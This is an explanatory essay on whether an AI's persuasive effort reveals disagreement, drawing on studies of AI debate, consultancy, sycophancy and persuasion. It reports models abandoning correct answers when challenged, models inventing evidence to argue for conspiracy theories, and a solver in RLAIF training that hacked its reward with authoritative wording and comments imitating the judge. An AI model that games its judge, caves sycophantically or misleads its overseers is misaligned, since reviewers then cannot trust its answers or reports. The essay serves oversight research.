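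Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100 per cent, whatever the topic and however unequal the debaters. By the end, their own estimates added up to about 167 per cent on average. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75 per cent.

The rise in confidence is as hard to justify as its level. A good argument can improve one side's chances only by reducing the other's, so if both debaters judged their chances sensibly, any gain in one's confidence would come with an equal loss in the other's. The timing of the estimates may explain part of the rise, because each model gave its estimate just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. But when a reply is expected, the estimate should already allow for it.

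In the debates between copies of the same model, confidence in winning rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent when models were told only that their opponent was equally capable. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, their confidence started at 50 per cent on average and still rose to 57.1 per cent.

This makes stated confidence a poor sign of disagreement. An overseer who flagged debates in which both sides ended above 75 per cent confidence, hoping to find those where the parties were furthest apart, would have flagged 35 per cent of the first set of self-debates and none after the explicit reminder. The debaters and topics were the same, so the difference came from a sentence in the instructions.

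People have the same bias but seem to vary more. *When Two LLMs Debate* compares the models with college debaters from an earlier study, who put their chances at 65 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The standard deviation was about 8 points for the models' opening estimates in debates against other models. A human debater's confidence might therefore at least help distinguish one debate from another, which estimates that hardly vary cannot do.

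None of this measures persuasive effort directly, because every debater gave three speeches regardless of its confidence, and the estimates were private. But if a model's public language follows its private estimate, both the winner and the loser will sound more certain as a debate goes on, and a rise in certainty would be a sign that the debate is nearly over.

### Models that drop correct answers

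Models that grow more confident in a debate can still abandon correct answers when challenged in a conversation. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning problems with known answers, and replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" without further information. The table shows how many correct answers each model then abandoned.

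| Model | Correct at first | Dropped after "Are you sure?" | Dropped after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its correct answers when asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its correct answers when asked whether it was sure, but changed 71 per cent of them when told it was wrong. Neither pattern seems to come from a stable estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

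Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released newer models since. Other measurements from 2026 also show that models change their answers when challenged, though at different rates. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers after being asked "Are you sure?" When users asserted something false, the models reversed 13 to 27.5 per cent of their initially correct judgments. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering, did so in 18 per cent of trials.

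How often a model backs down depends so much on the setting that a single figure can mislead. GPT-5.2, which dropped 72 correct answers in Saadat and Nemzer's test, abandoned its claim in only 0.8 per cent of Alnasser and colleagues' conversations, the lowest rate of their 14 models. The two studies used different questions, and models may give up a mathematical result more easily than a historical fact. The wording of the challenge also mattered in Alnasser and colleagues' study. When warned that its advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 percentage points less often than usual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often.

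Kumaran and colleagues (2025), whom Alnasser and colleagues cite, found that models are overconfident in their first answer but also overreact to contradiction. This may help explain how one model can be both stubborn and compliant. Whether the model keeps its answer or gives in could then depend on details such as how a user phrases an objection.

Giving way is a bigger problem than stubbornness for a flag that uses persuasive effort to detect disagreement. If a user tells a model that a correct answer is wrong, and the model apologises and supplies a different one, the exchange ends in agreement. Nothing in it looks like persuasive effort, although the two disagreed and the correct answer was lost. Saadat and Nemzer contradicted Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 131 of its correct answers, and it kept its answer in 38 cases. A flag that reacted when the model defended itself could have caught at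 most those 38.

### When giving way is useful

A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because it could not correct its mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) therefore measures two rates. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that become right after a challenge, and the cave rate, k, is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a model is right at first with probability a, a challenge changes its accuracy by

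(1 − a)·c − a·k.

Challenging the model raises its accuracy on average only if a is less than c/(c + k).

This threshold varies widely between models in Saadat and Nemzer's figures. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 of its 31 wrong answers and abandoned 2 of its 169 right ones, so the question helps if the model is right less than about 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 corrected 6 of its 67 wrong answers and abandoned 72 of its 133 right ones, so its threshold is about 14 per cent. An overseer who routinely asked GPT-5.2 whether it was sure about problems like these would have made its answers much worse.

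*Room to Reconsider* also found that models' correction rate was 6 to 31 percentage points higher when they could write a full reply before committing to a final answer than when they had to be brief. The cave rate changed far less. A long reply to a challenge can therefore mean that the model is working out what it got wrong. An overseer who saw only the word count could not distinguish this from GPT-4 adding statistics, but one who read the whole reply would see whether the answer had changed.

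Backing down may also reveal more about a model's doubt than arguing does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) sorted questions by how certain models were of their answers before any challenge. When asked "Are you sure?", released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of. They also dropped between 6 and 52 per cent, depending on the model, of the fifth they were most certain of. Versions without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant mostly kept their answers, so the tendency to back down seems to come from that training.

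Overseers could ask "Are you sure?" and treat a change of answer as a sign of doubt. This might work reasonably well for a model that changes 6 per cent of its firmest answers when asked, but for one that changes 52 per cent, it would cause many false alarms, and the overseer would still have to decide which of the two answers to believe.

The results are better when the challenge contains an argument and either side can change its answer. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) gave two reasoning models about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on cause and effect. One model answered and the other looked for flaws. The exchange ended if they agreed. Otherwise, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and if it kept its answer, the second had a final turn. Accuracy rose from 78.0 to 87.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 84.2 to 89.4 per cent for Qwen3.

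In one of their examples, talent and hard work are negatively correlated among people admitted to elite institutions. DeepSeek-R1 first concludes that talent affects effort. Qwen3 explains that selection alone can produce the correlation, since someone with less talent must have worked harder to get in, and DeepSeek-R1 rightly changes its answer in response.

This procedure also makes length a reliable sign of disagreement, much as in Ding and Pivato's model of a group in which only dissenters speak. Its stopping rule allows a third turn only if the models gave different answers, so the signal does not depend on the models' tendency to argue.

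A challenge such as "You are wrong!" signals both that someone disagrees and that there may be a reason to. *Who Flips?* (2026) separates the two by giving a model a coherent argument for a wrong answer in a fresh session, without saying that a user disagrees. In the code-review example, a reviewer could likewise present the objection about simultaneous payments as an anonymous note in a fresh session. If the AI defended its change against the reviewer but accepted the same objection from the note, its defence would be weak evidence about the code.

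### Overseers who do not argue back

People seem to hold back when they think they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies with Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were led to believe they were talking to another participant, and others to a chatbot. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position.

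Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded than the other group. Both groups began with the same disagreement, since the model always took the opposite view. An overseer who used participants' effort to judge how far they disagreed would therefore have underestimated the disagreement in the group that believed it was talking to an AI.

The reason seems to be that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many said an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. This fits Gal and Rucker's experiment with Mac users, in which doubt led people to argue harder only if the listener seemed open to persuasion. The belief is strange, though, because AI systems may abandon a correct answer when someone asks whether they are sure.

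Choosing when to exercise is a matter of taste, and nobody has to answer for the result. But a software engineer who will take the blame for a faulty payments system has a reason to object even if the AI never concedes, because the objection may stop the change or warn a colleague. People with such responsibilities could therefore be less likely to stop objecting when they expect the AI not to concede. Still, a busy reviewer who thinks the AI will only repeat itself might well write "OK, if you're sure" and move on.

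That reply could mean that the AI has persuaded the reviewer, or that the reviewer still has doubts but has stopped mentioning them. Tomaino's results suggest that both are more likely when the other party is an AI. A private question afterwards, like the one Waters and Hans asked jurors, would identify reviewers who still disagree. It would miss those who never raised their best objection and changed their minds as a result. To find them, a team would need to record each reviewer's opinion before the conversation with the AI.

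Mild objections may also lead to mild replies. If models apologize less when challenged gently, and GPT-4 brought in its wider range of appeals only when consultants kept questioning it, then a reviewer who gently raises a concern once will tend to get a brief, calm reply, and the transcript would look as if nobody had disagreed.

### The longer reply in the code review

In the code-review example, the reviewer objected plainly, and the AI replied with a message three times as long that contained six pieces of evidence and the word "unquestionably". This resembles the first stage of GPT-4's behaviour with the consultants. The reviewer can see from the reply, without measuring anything, that the AI has responded to the objection and is standing by its recommendation.

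The AI's long defence of its change does not show that the change is unsafe, because nobody has established that AI systems defend wrong answers at greater length than right ones. Its stronger wording adds little evidence, since debaters on both sides of a question become more confident. If the AI had apologised and withdrawn the change, that would have been weak evidence of a fault, because models often withdraw correct answers.

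Depending on the model, an answer kept after a challenge may be more or less likely to be right than the model's first answers overall. When told "You are wrong!", Gemini 3 Pro kept 155 correct answers and at most 20 wrong ones, so at least 89 per cent of the answers it kept were right, compared with 84.5 per cent of all its first answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 38 correct answers and up to 58 wrong ones, so its share could have been as low as 40 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent at first. A reviewer could therefore take some comfort when Gemini kept its answer, but might have had reason to worry when Claude did.

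A team could find out which kind of AI it has by testing it on old changes already known to be sound or faulty. The team could raise the same sort of objection to both, then compare how often the AI gives way and how much it writes when it does not. If the AI's replies triple in length whether the change is sound or faulty, the reviewer can ignore the length and read the six pieces of evidence.

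## Whether stronger persuasion leads judges to the truth

The fourth premise of the argument for a flag is that persuasive effort sways judges even when the claim is false. A reviewer who ignores the length of an AI's reply still has to read its evidence, and good presentation can make that evidence convincing even when the conclusion is wrong. Supporters of rewarding persuasion can accept this premise because they expect the side with the truth to gain more when both sides of a debate argue as well as they can.

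### Why the truth might have an advantage

A false claim has to fit everything else the judge could find out, while an opponent needs only one contradiction and can choose where to look. Suppose the AI in the code-review example writes that one of its tests covers simultaneous payments. If that is false, the reviewer can open the test and see that it makes one payment at a time. The AI must then withdraw the claim or defend it with another false one, which the reviewer can also check. If the claim is true, opening the test only helps the AI. An opponent who wants to win has a reason to check claims like this.

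Economists have a related argument that does not depend on lies being hard to defend. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) considers people who want to influence a decision and can hide facts but not misstate them, because the decision-maker can check whatever they report. If only one such person has the facts, the decision-maker must be sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news. For example, a buyer who asks about a used car's mileage and gets no answer should assume it is high, and a naive buyer who considers only what the seller mentions will pay too much.

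Competition can protect even a naive decision-maker. Suppose two people with opposed interests both know all the facts. Whenever the facts disclosed so far point to the wrong decision, one of them would benefit from the right decision and so has a reason to disclose the missing facts. Debate gives the two sides opposed interests, since one side's win is the other's loss, but it does not guarantee that both know the relevant facts or that the judge can check them. A dishonest debater may also build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it contains an error but cannot find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

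Neither argument implies that more persuasion always helps. When both sides argue equally hard, their efforts cancel out in the contest formula, so if side one is right, it wins with probability f/(1 + f) at any level of effort. Better arguing makes the judge more accurate only if it increases f, meaning it helps the side with the truth more than the other side, and only experiments can show whether it does.

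### Debates about hidden stories

In the first experiments, two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about passages of text. A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success by giving the debaters a story that the judge could not read and letting them quote from it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. The team also compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones and found evidence that greater skill made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

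*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested debate between AI models using questions about science-fiction stories. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. When AI models were the judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent.

The researchers made debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument, 16 in the main tests. Another model, which had not read the story and did not know the right answer, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. In a tournament among 20 debaters, models were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. AI judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is probably the best evidence for rewarding persuasion,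 because choosing arguments only for their effect on a judge made judges more accurate.

However, Khan and colleagues limited these debaters to 150 words per argument because AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. In a side experiment, debaters who aimed for 200 or 300 words earned higher ratings than those who aimed for 100. The main result therefore supports choosing better arguments of a fixed length, but provides little evidence on whether judges benefit when debaters write more. AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weakest judge became much less accurate after the second.

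A tool also helped the judges check evidence by marking every quotation that matched the story. AI judges were most accurate when they saw quotations alone. They did worse when the debaters added arguments in their own words, and worse still when they saw arguments without quotations. The quotations seem to have helped the side with the right answer, and the debaters' own words seem to have helped the other side. Khan and colleagues warn that without the tool a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

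These conditions are close to those of Milgrom and Roberts, since both debaters knew the facts and the judge could check what they quoted. A code review can have similar conditions if the participants can link to a line of code or a test result. Participants have much less to quote when they debate whether a risk is acceptable.

### Judges who see the same material

When the judge cannot read the story being debated, debaters can help simply by showing the judge the passages that matter. When the judge already has all the material, they can help only by pointing out something the judge has missed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to mathematics, coding, logic and problems that include images. Judges were more accurate with debate on every task when the consultant's side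 was assigned at random.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though, because half of the consultants defend a wrong answer. A judge who answers the question alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat it when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same material. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies.

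In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that many people have not followed. For example, a person who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably misjudge a question about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each person answered a question, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

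| Procedure | Judged by | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
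| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the improvement was statistically significant only for plain debate and the two kinds of vote.

Debates mostly changed the minds of people who had been wrong, which the averages don't show. Of the 54 people who were wrong before a debate, 19 (35 per cent) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right (11 per cent) switched to the wrong one. Consultants changed more minds overall, but at similar rates whether people had been right or wrong. After a consultancy, 16 of 39 people corrected a wrong answer (41 per cent) and 18 of 41 abandoned a right one (44 per cent). On a scale from 0 to 100, people's confidence also rose more with a consultant (from 57 to 73) than with a debate (from 58 to 68).

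The debate group happened to start with fewer right answers than the consultancy group, and the difference between their final scores (57.6 and 48.8 per cent) is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them. But the pattern of people changing their minds is hard to explain by luck or guessing alone, and it fits the earlier findings of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues.

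A judge's confidence after a debate can help identify verdicts that need a second look. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts given with less than 75 per cent confidence, people were right on 94 per cent of the remaining questions, which made up 65 per cent of the total. Carro and colleagues found a weaker effect, with accuracy of 61 per cent across all the verdicts they pooled and 75 per cent among the most confident 28 per cent.

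### Panels and AI judges

For the two votes in the table, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided, rather than running separate experiments. Across the experiments where people answered the question that had been debated, about 59 per cent were right after reading the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63 per cent of the time, which is close to how majority voting did. Weighting the votes by confidence was slightly more accurate.

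Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Among people who discussed the question with one another after reading the debate, 63.0 per cent were right before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. For a panel of human reviewers, collecting private verdicts after a debate therefore seems at least as good as having the reviewers argue about it, and takes less time.

AI judges gained less from debate and sometimes scored lower after it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models may have gained little because they had already learned many of the facts in training. That would not explain why a model would get worse, however, and Gemma's result suggests that a weak judge can find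 a well-written false argument hard to reject.

The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false view of the general topic. With a false view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 per cent of the time before a debate and 8 per cent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent. These figures may partly reflect how the models handled conflicting instructions, because the researchers told them both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

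In some tests, several AI judges with different assigned views read a debate and then discussed it. When the judges were three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the three had to agree, the dissenter gave way 54 per cent of the time.

In these uniform panels, lone judges with the correct answer gave it up more often (29.3 per cent of the time) than lone judges with the wrong answer (21.1 per cent), even though the correct ones had been more confident. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), so it is weak evidence against the idea that truth is easier to defend. Panels drawn from five different models showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, judges in a correct minority gave way 11.1 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per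 cent for those in a mistaken minority. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mixture of models may not be the whole reason for the reversal.

### When a critic helps

Results from judges who see the same material are so uneven that an overseer needs a way to predict when an opponent will help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers one. In its experiments, a model tried to solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles. A critic, which was a copy of the same model and was not assigned a side, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Finally, a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

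The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised right and wrong solutions, weighting the two equally. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objections before deciding. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence.

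Where critics helped, they did so mainly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more right ones. Adding a second advocate on the programming problems did not help as much, so the benefit did not come merely from having more argument to read. Later rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts, so nearly all of the benefit came from one good objection.

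Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the critics and judges that did well were also the more capable models. But a team can easily test the rule before relying on a critic. It could give its AI reviewer 50 old code changes, half of them faulty, and see whether the reviewer identifies the faulty ones better than the judge, the person or model who makes the final decision. The team could then read a few of the judge's decisions to see whether the judge had opened the files the reviewer mentioned.

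### Persuasion with nobody to answer it

With only one speaker, the judge's accuracy depends on how much the truth helps that speaker. Suppose a consultant defends the right answer half the time, and wins the judge over with probability t when right and w when wrong. The judge then ends up right with probability

½ + ½(t − w).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between t and w. A consultant who won every time would leave the judge right exactly half the time. Khan and colleagues saw consultancy move in this direction when they selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness. Consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and AI judges became less accurate. The most common mistake among human judges was failing to get a consultant with the wrong answer to reveal the crucial quotations, which an opponent would have had good reason to supply.

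Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that the truth had no advantage in a similar situation. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question that the student had been unsure about. It persuaded the student 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong. Students went from being right 51 per cent of the time to 47 per cent, as the formula predicts.

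The gap between 76 and 82 per cent could be due to chance, and the students were easy to sway on the questions they discussed. Across the paper's four experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident of their own answer. Learning the correct answer after each conversation protected people from being misled. With this feedback, they followed a reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without it, they followed the reliable one 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent.

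Methods that make a lone AI more persuasive can also make it less truthful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. Both methods worked by getting the models to draw on more information, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.

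In their 2026 comparison of AI with canvassers and champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 under the limits on speed and length that let coached debaters match it.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent, which suggests that false claims also helped to persuade. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

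This strongly supports the premise that effort moves judges whether or not the claim being argued is true, at least when the effort consists of supplying facts. It gives no such support for rhetorical intensity. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and controlling for this difference did not reduce its advantage. Persuasion was also more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words. Counting factual claims would therefore be a better way to detect the kind of effort that changes minds than searching for words like "unquestionably".

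### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Many positions in the political experiments were matters of opinion, so those experiments cannot show whether an AI argues better for true conclusions than for false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using conspiracy theories that were nearly all false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name one they were unsure about, then assigned an AI to argue for or against it.

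A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued in favour, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not significant for either version. People rated the arguments for the theory from the version without safeguards as stronger and more informative than its arguments against. But the truth had an advantage in producing large changes. After hearing the case against the theory, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points away from it, while only 7 per cent moved that far towards it after hearing the case in favour.

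The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Its arguments against the theories were about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments in favour now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The rise was smaller partly because, in about 15 per cent of the conversations meant to promote a theory, GPT-4o did not argue for it and often ended up arguing against it.

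Accuracy did not remove the problem entirely, because a speaker can still mislead by leaving out facts. In the code-review example, the AI could truthfully report that six tests passed without mentioning that none of them made two payments at once. A reviewer checking each statement would find nothing false, but an opponent who knew the code would ask about the missing test. Milgrom and Roberts argue that competition corrects this kind of omission.

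Four newer models differed in their willingness to mislead when the researchers allowed them to invent evidence. When instructed to argue for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in at least 88 per cent of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in 21 per cent and usually argued against the theory instead, so people came away believing it less. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly declines to argue for falsehoods, but an overseer could not count on an AI with other goals to do the same.

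People who had heard a case for a theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the first AI's false claims in a second conversation. Among those who had talked to the version without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The late rebuttal therefore more than undid the persuasion, although learning of the deception probably caused some of the drop, and the first AI could not reply as it would in a debate.

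### Fading effects and lasting decisions

Experiments like these may overstate how much AI persuasion matters in ordinary life. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study were paid volunteers, and their conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend arguing with a stranger's chatbot. Among participants contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

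Some effects extended to behaviour. In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, when the researchers offered another chance to donate, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

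What people will say in public can also differ from what they believe. Across the four newer models, arguments against a conspiracy theory reduced the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that proportion by at most about 9 points, even with models that changed private beliefs equally in both directions. People seem to be more careful when others will see the result, and a reviewer whose name is on an approval may be too.

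But fading effects offer an overseer little protection. If an AI persuades a reviewer to approve the payments change this afternoon, the software could be handling money tonight, and doubts ten months later would come too late. Oversight decisions resemble the charity donation, which people made at the end of the conversation and could not take back. However, a reviewer can run a test or ask a colleague before deciding, while the volunteers usually had only the conversation to rely on.

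### Someone able and willing to rebut

Rewarding persuasion is safest in a debate where someone is able and willing to rebut each speaker. The best evidence for this comes from studies that compared debate with consultancy on the same questions. Comparing the story debates with the political conversations is less reliable because the topics, models and judges all differ.

Having an opponent does not by itself lead the judge to the truth. An opponent who knows no more than the judge may have nothing useful to say, as in the two pairs of models for which a critic made no difference. An opponent may also see no point in objecting, like the people in Tomaino's studies who argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. Rewarding debaters for winning gives them a reason to object, but the judge still has to check their objections, and a length limit keeps either side from winning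 just by saying more.

Rewarding persuasion is hard to justify when nobody can rebut the speaker. A manager who has to approve the payments change after hearing only from the AI that wrote it is in the position of a consultancy judge, and a more persuasive AI would make the manager's approval less informative. The manager could ask an engineer for the strongest objection, or record which of the AI's past recommendations turned out well, since such feedback helped people stop following a bad adviser.

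Asking a second AI to review the change would be cheaper than asking an engineer. But if the second AI is a copy of the first, it may overlook simultaneous payments for the same reason, and the manager would then have two confident recommendations and no rebuttal.

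## What training does to persuasive effort

The argument for a flag also depends on the flag still working after participants adapt to it. People adapt when they notice what gets their work held up, but an AI system can adapt without noticing, because developers may train it on the judge's verdicts, and training reinforces whatever won favourable ones. Most of the debates described so far used models as released, at most picking the most convincing of several drafts. Training on verdicts changes the model itself, so a long or emphatic argument may no longer indicate what it did before.

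### When the verdict becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For a task with no answer key, such as summarising a long document fairly, the score can come from another AI model acting as judge. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. It reinforces summaries that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are fair.

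Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge accepts short explanations of right answers 60 per cent of the time and short explanations of wrong answers 40 per cent of the time. For long explanations, the figures are 75 and 60 per cent. A model that gives short explanations of wrong answers could raise its acceptance rate by 20 percentage points either by getting the answers right or by writing longer explanations. It will probably learn to write longer explanations first, because that one habit raises acceptance on every kind of problem, while getting the answers right requires learning to solve each kind.

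Before training, the model may have written more when a question was hard or when somebody objected, so an overseer could have learned something from the length of its replies. After training, it writes at length about everything, because the judge favors long replies whatever the question. Reply length then reflects the judge's preference more than the difficulty of the question or any disagreement about it.

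Wen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can encourage answers that convince human judges but are factually wrong.

Debate is supposed to help because an opponent trained to win is rewarded for exposing such answers. The first attempts to train debaters were discouraging, and one in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported a success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their model debated itself about passages of text and was assigned the wrong answer half the time, so training could improve its arguments but not its choice of answer.

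### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether debate could protect a judge while a model trained on its verdicts. (Reward hacking means exploiting errors in a reward, and includes judge hacking.) The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and stayed the same throughout. The problems had known answers, but in the main comparison the researchers used these answers only for measurement.

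The model played both solver and critic. The solver reasoned privately and then wrote out a solution, which the critic read and critiqued. The judge read both the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. The researchers also trained a solver directly on the true answers, to show what training with an error-free judge could achieve.

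The judge model solved about 66 per cent of the problems when it tried them itself. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was grading a model that was better at mathematics than it was.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. It equals

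(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, while FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.69. Suppose the solver then learns to exploit the judge, who now accepts 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are still correct for 74 of the 100 solutions, but the coefficient has fallen to 0.29 because the judge now accepts almost everything.

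In the baseline, the judge became steadily less reliable. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and insert comments imitating the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

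With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver stayed close to its best accuracy. On problems held back from training, the solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when it was trained on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers.

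The two-point gain is small. It comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the ceiling comes from only one run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They care more that accuracy did not collapse. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when a model has reached its peak, so a developer would probably train past it.

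### Arguing harder over the same problems

These results support using debate to train a solver, but they are evidence against treating the critic's effort as informative. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy would then collapse. With a 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

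The critic learned to argue harder because training rewarded it, even though the pool of problems and the judge were the same at the end of training as at the start. Each problem had one right answer, so none was a contested judgment.

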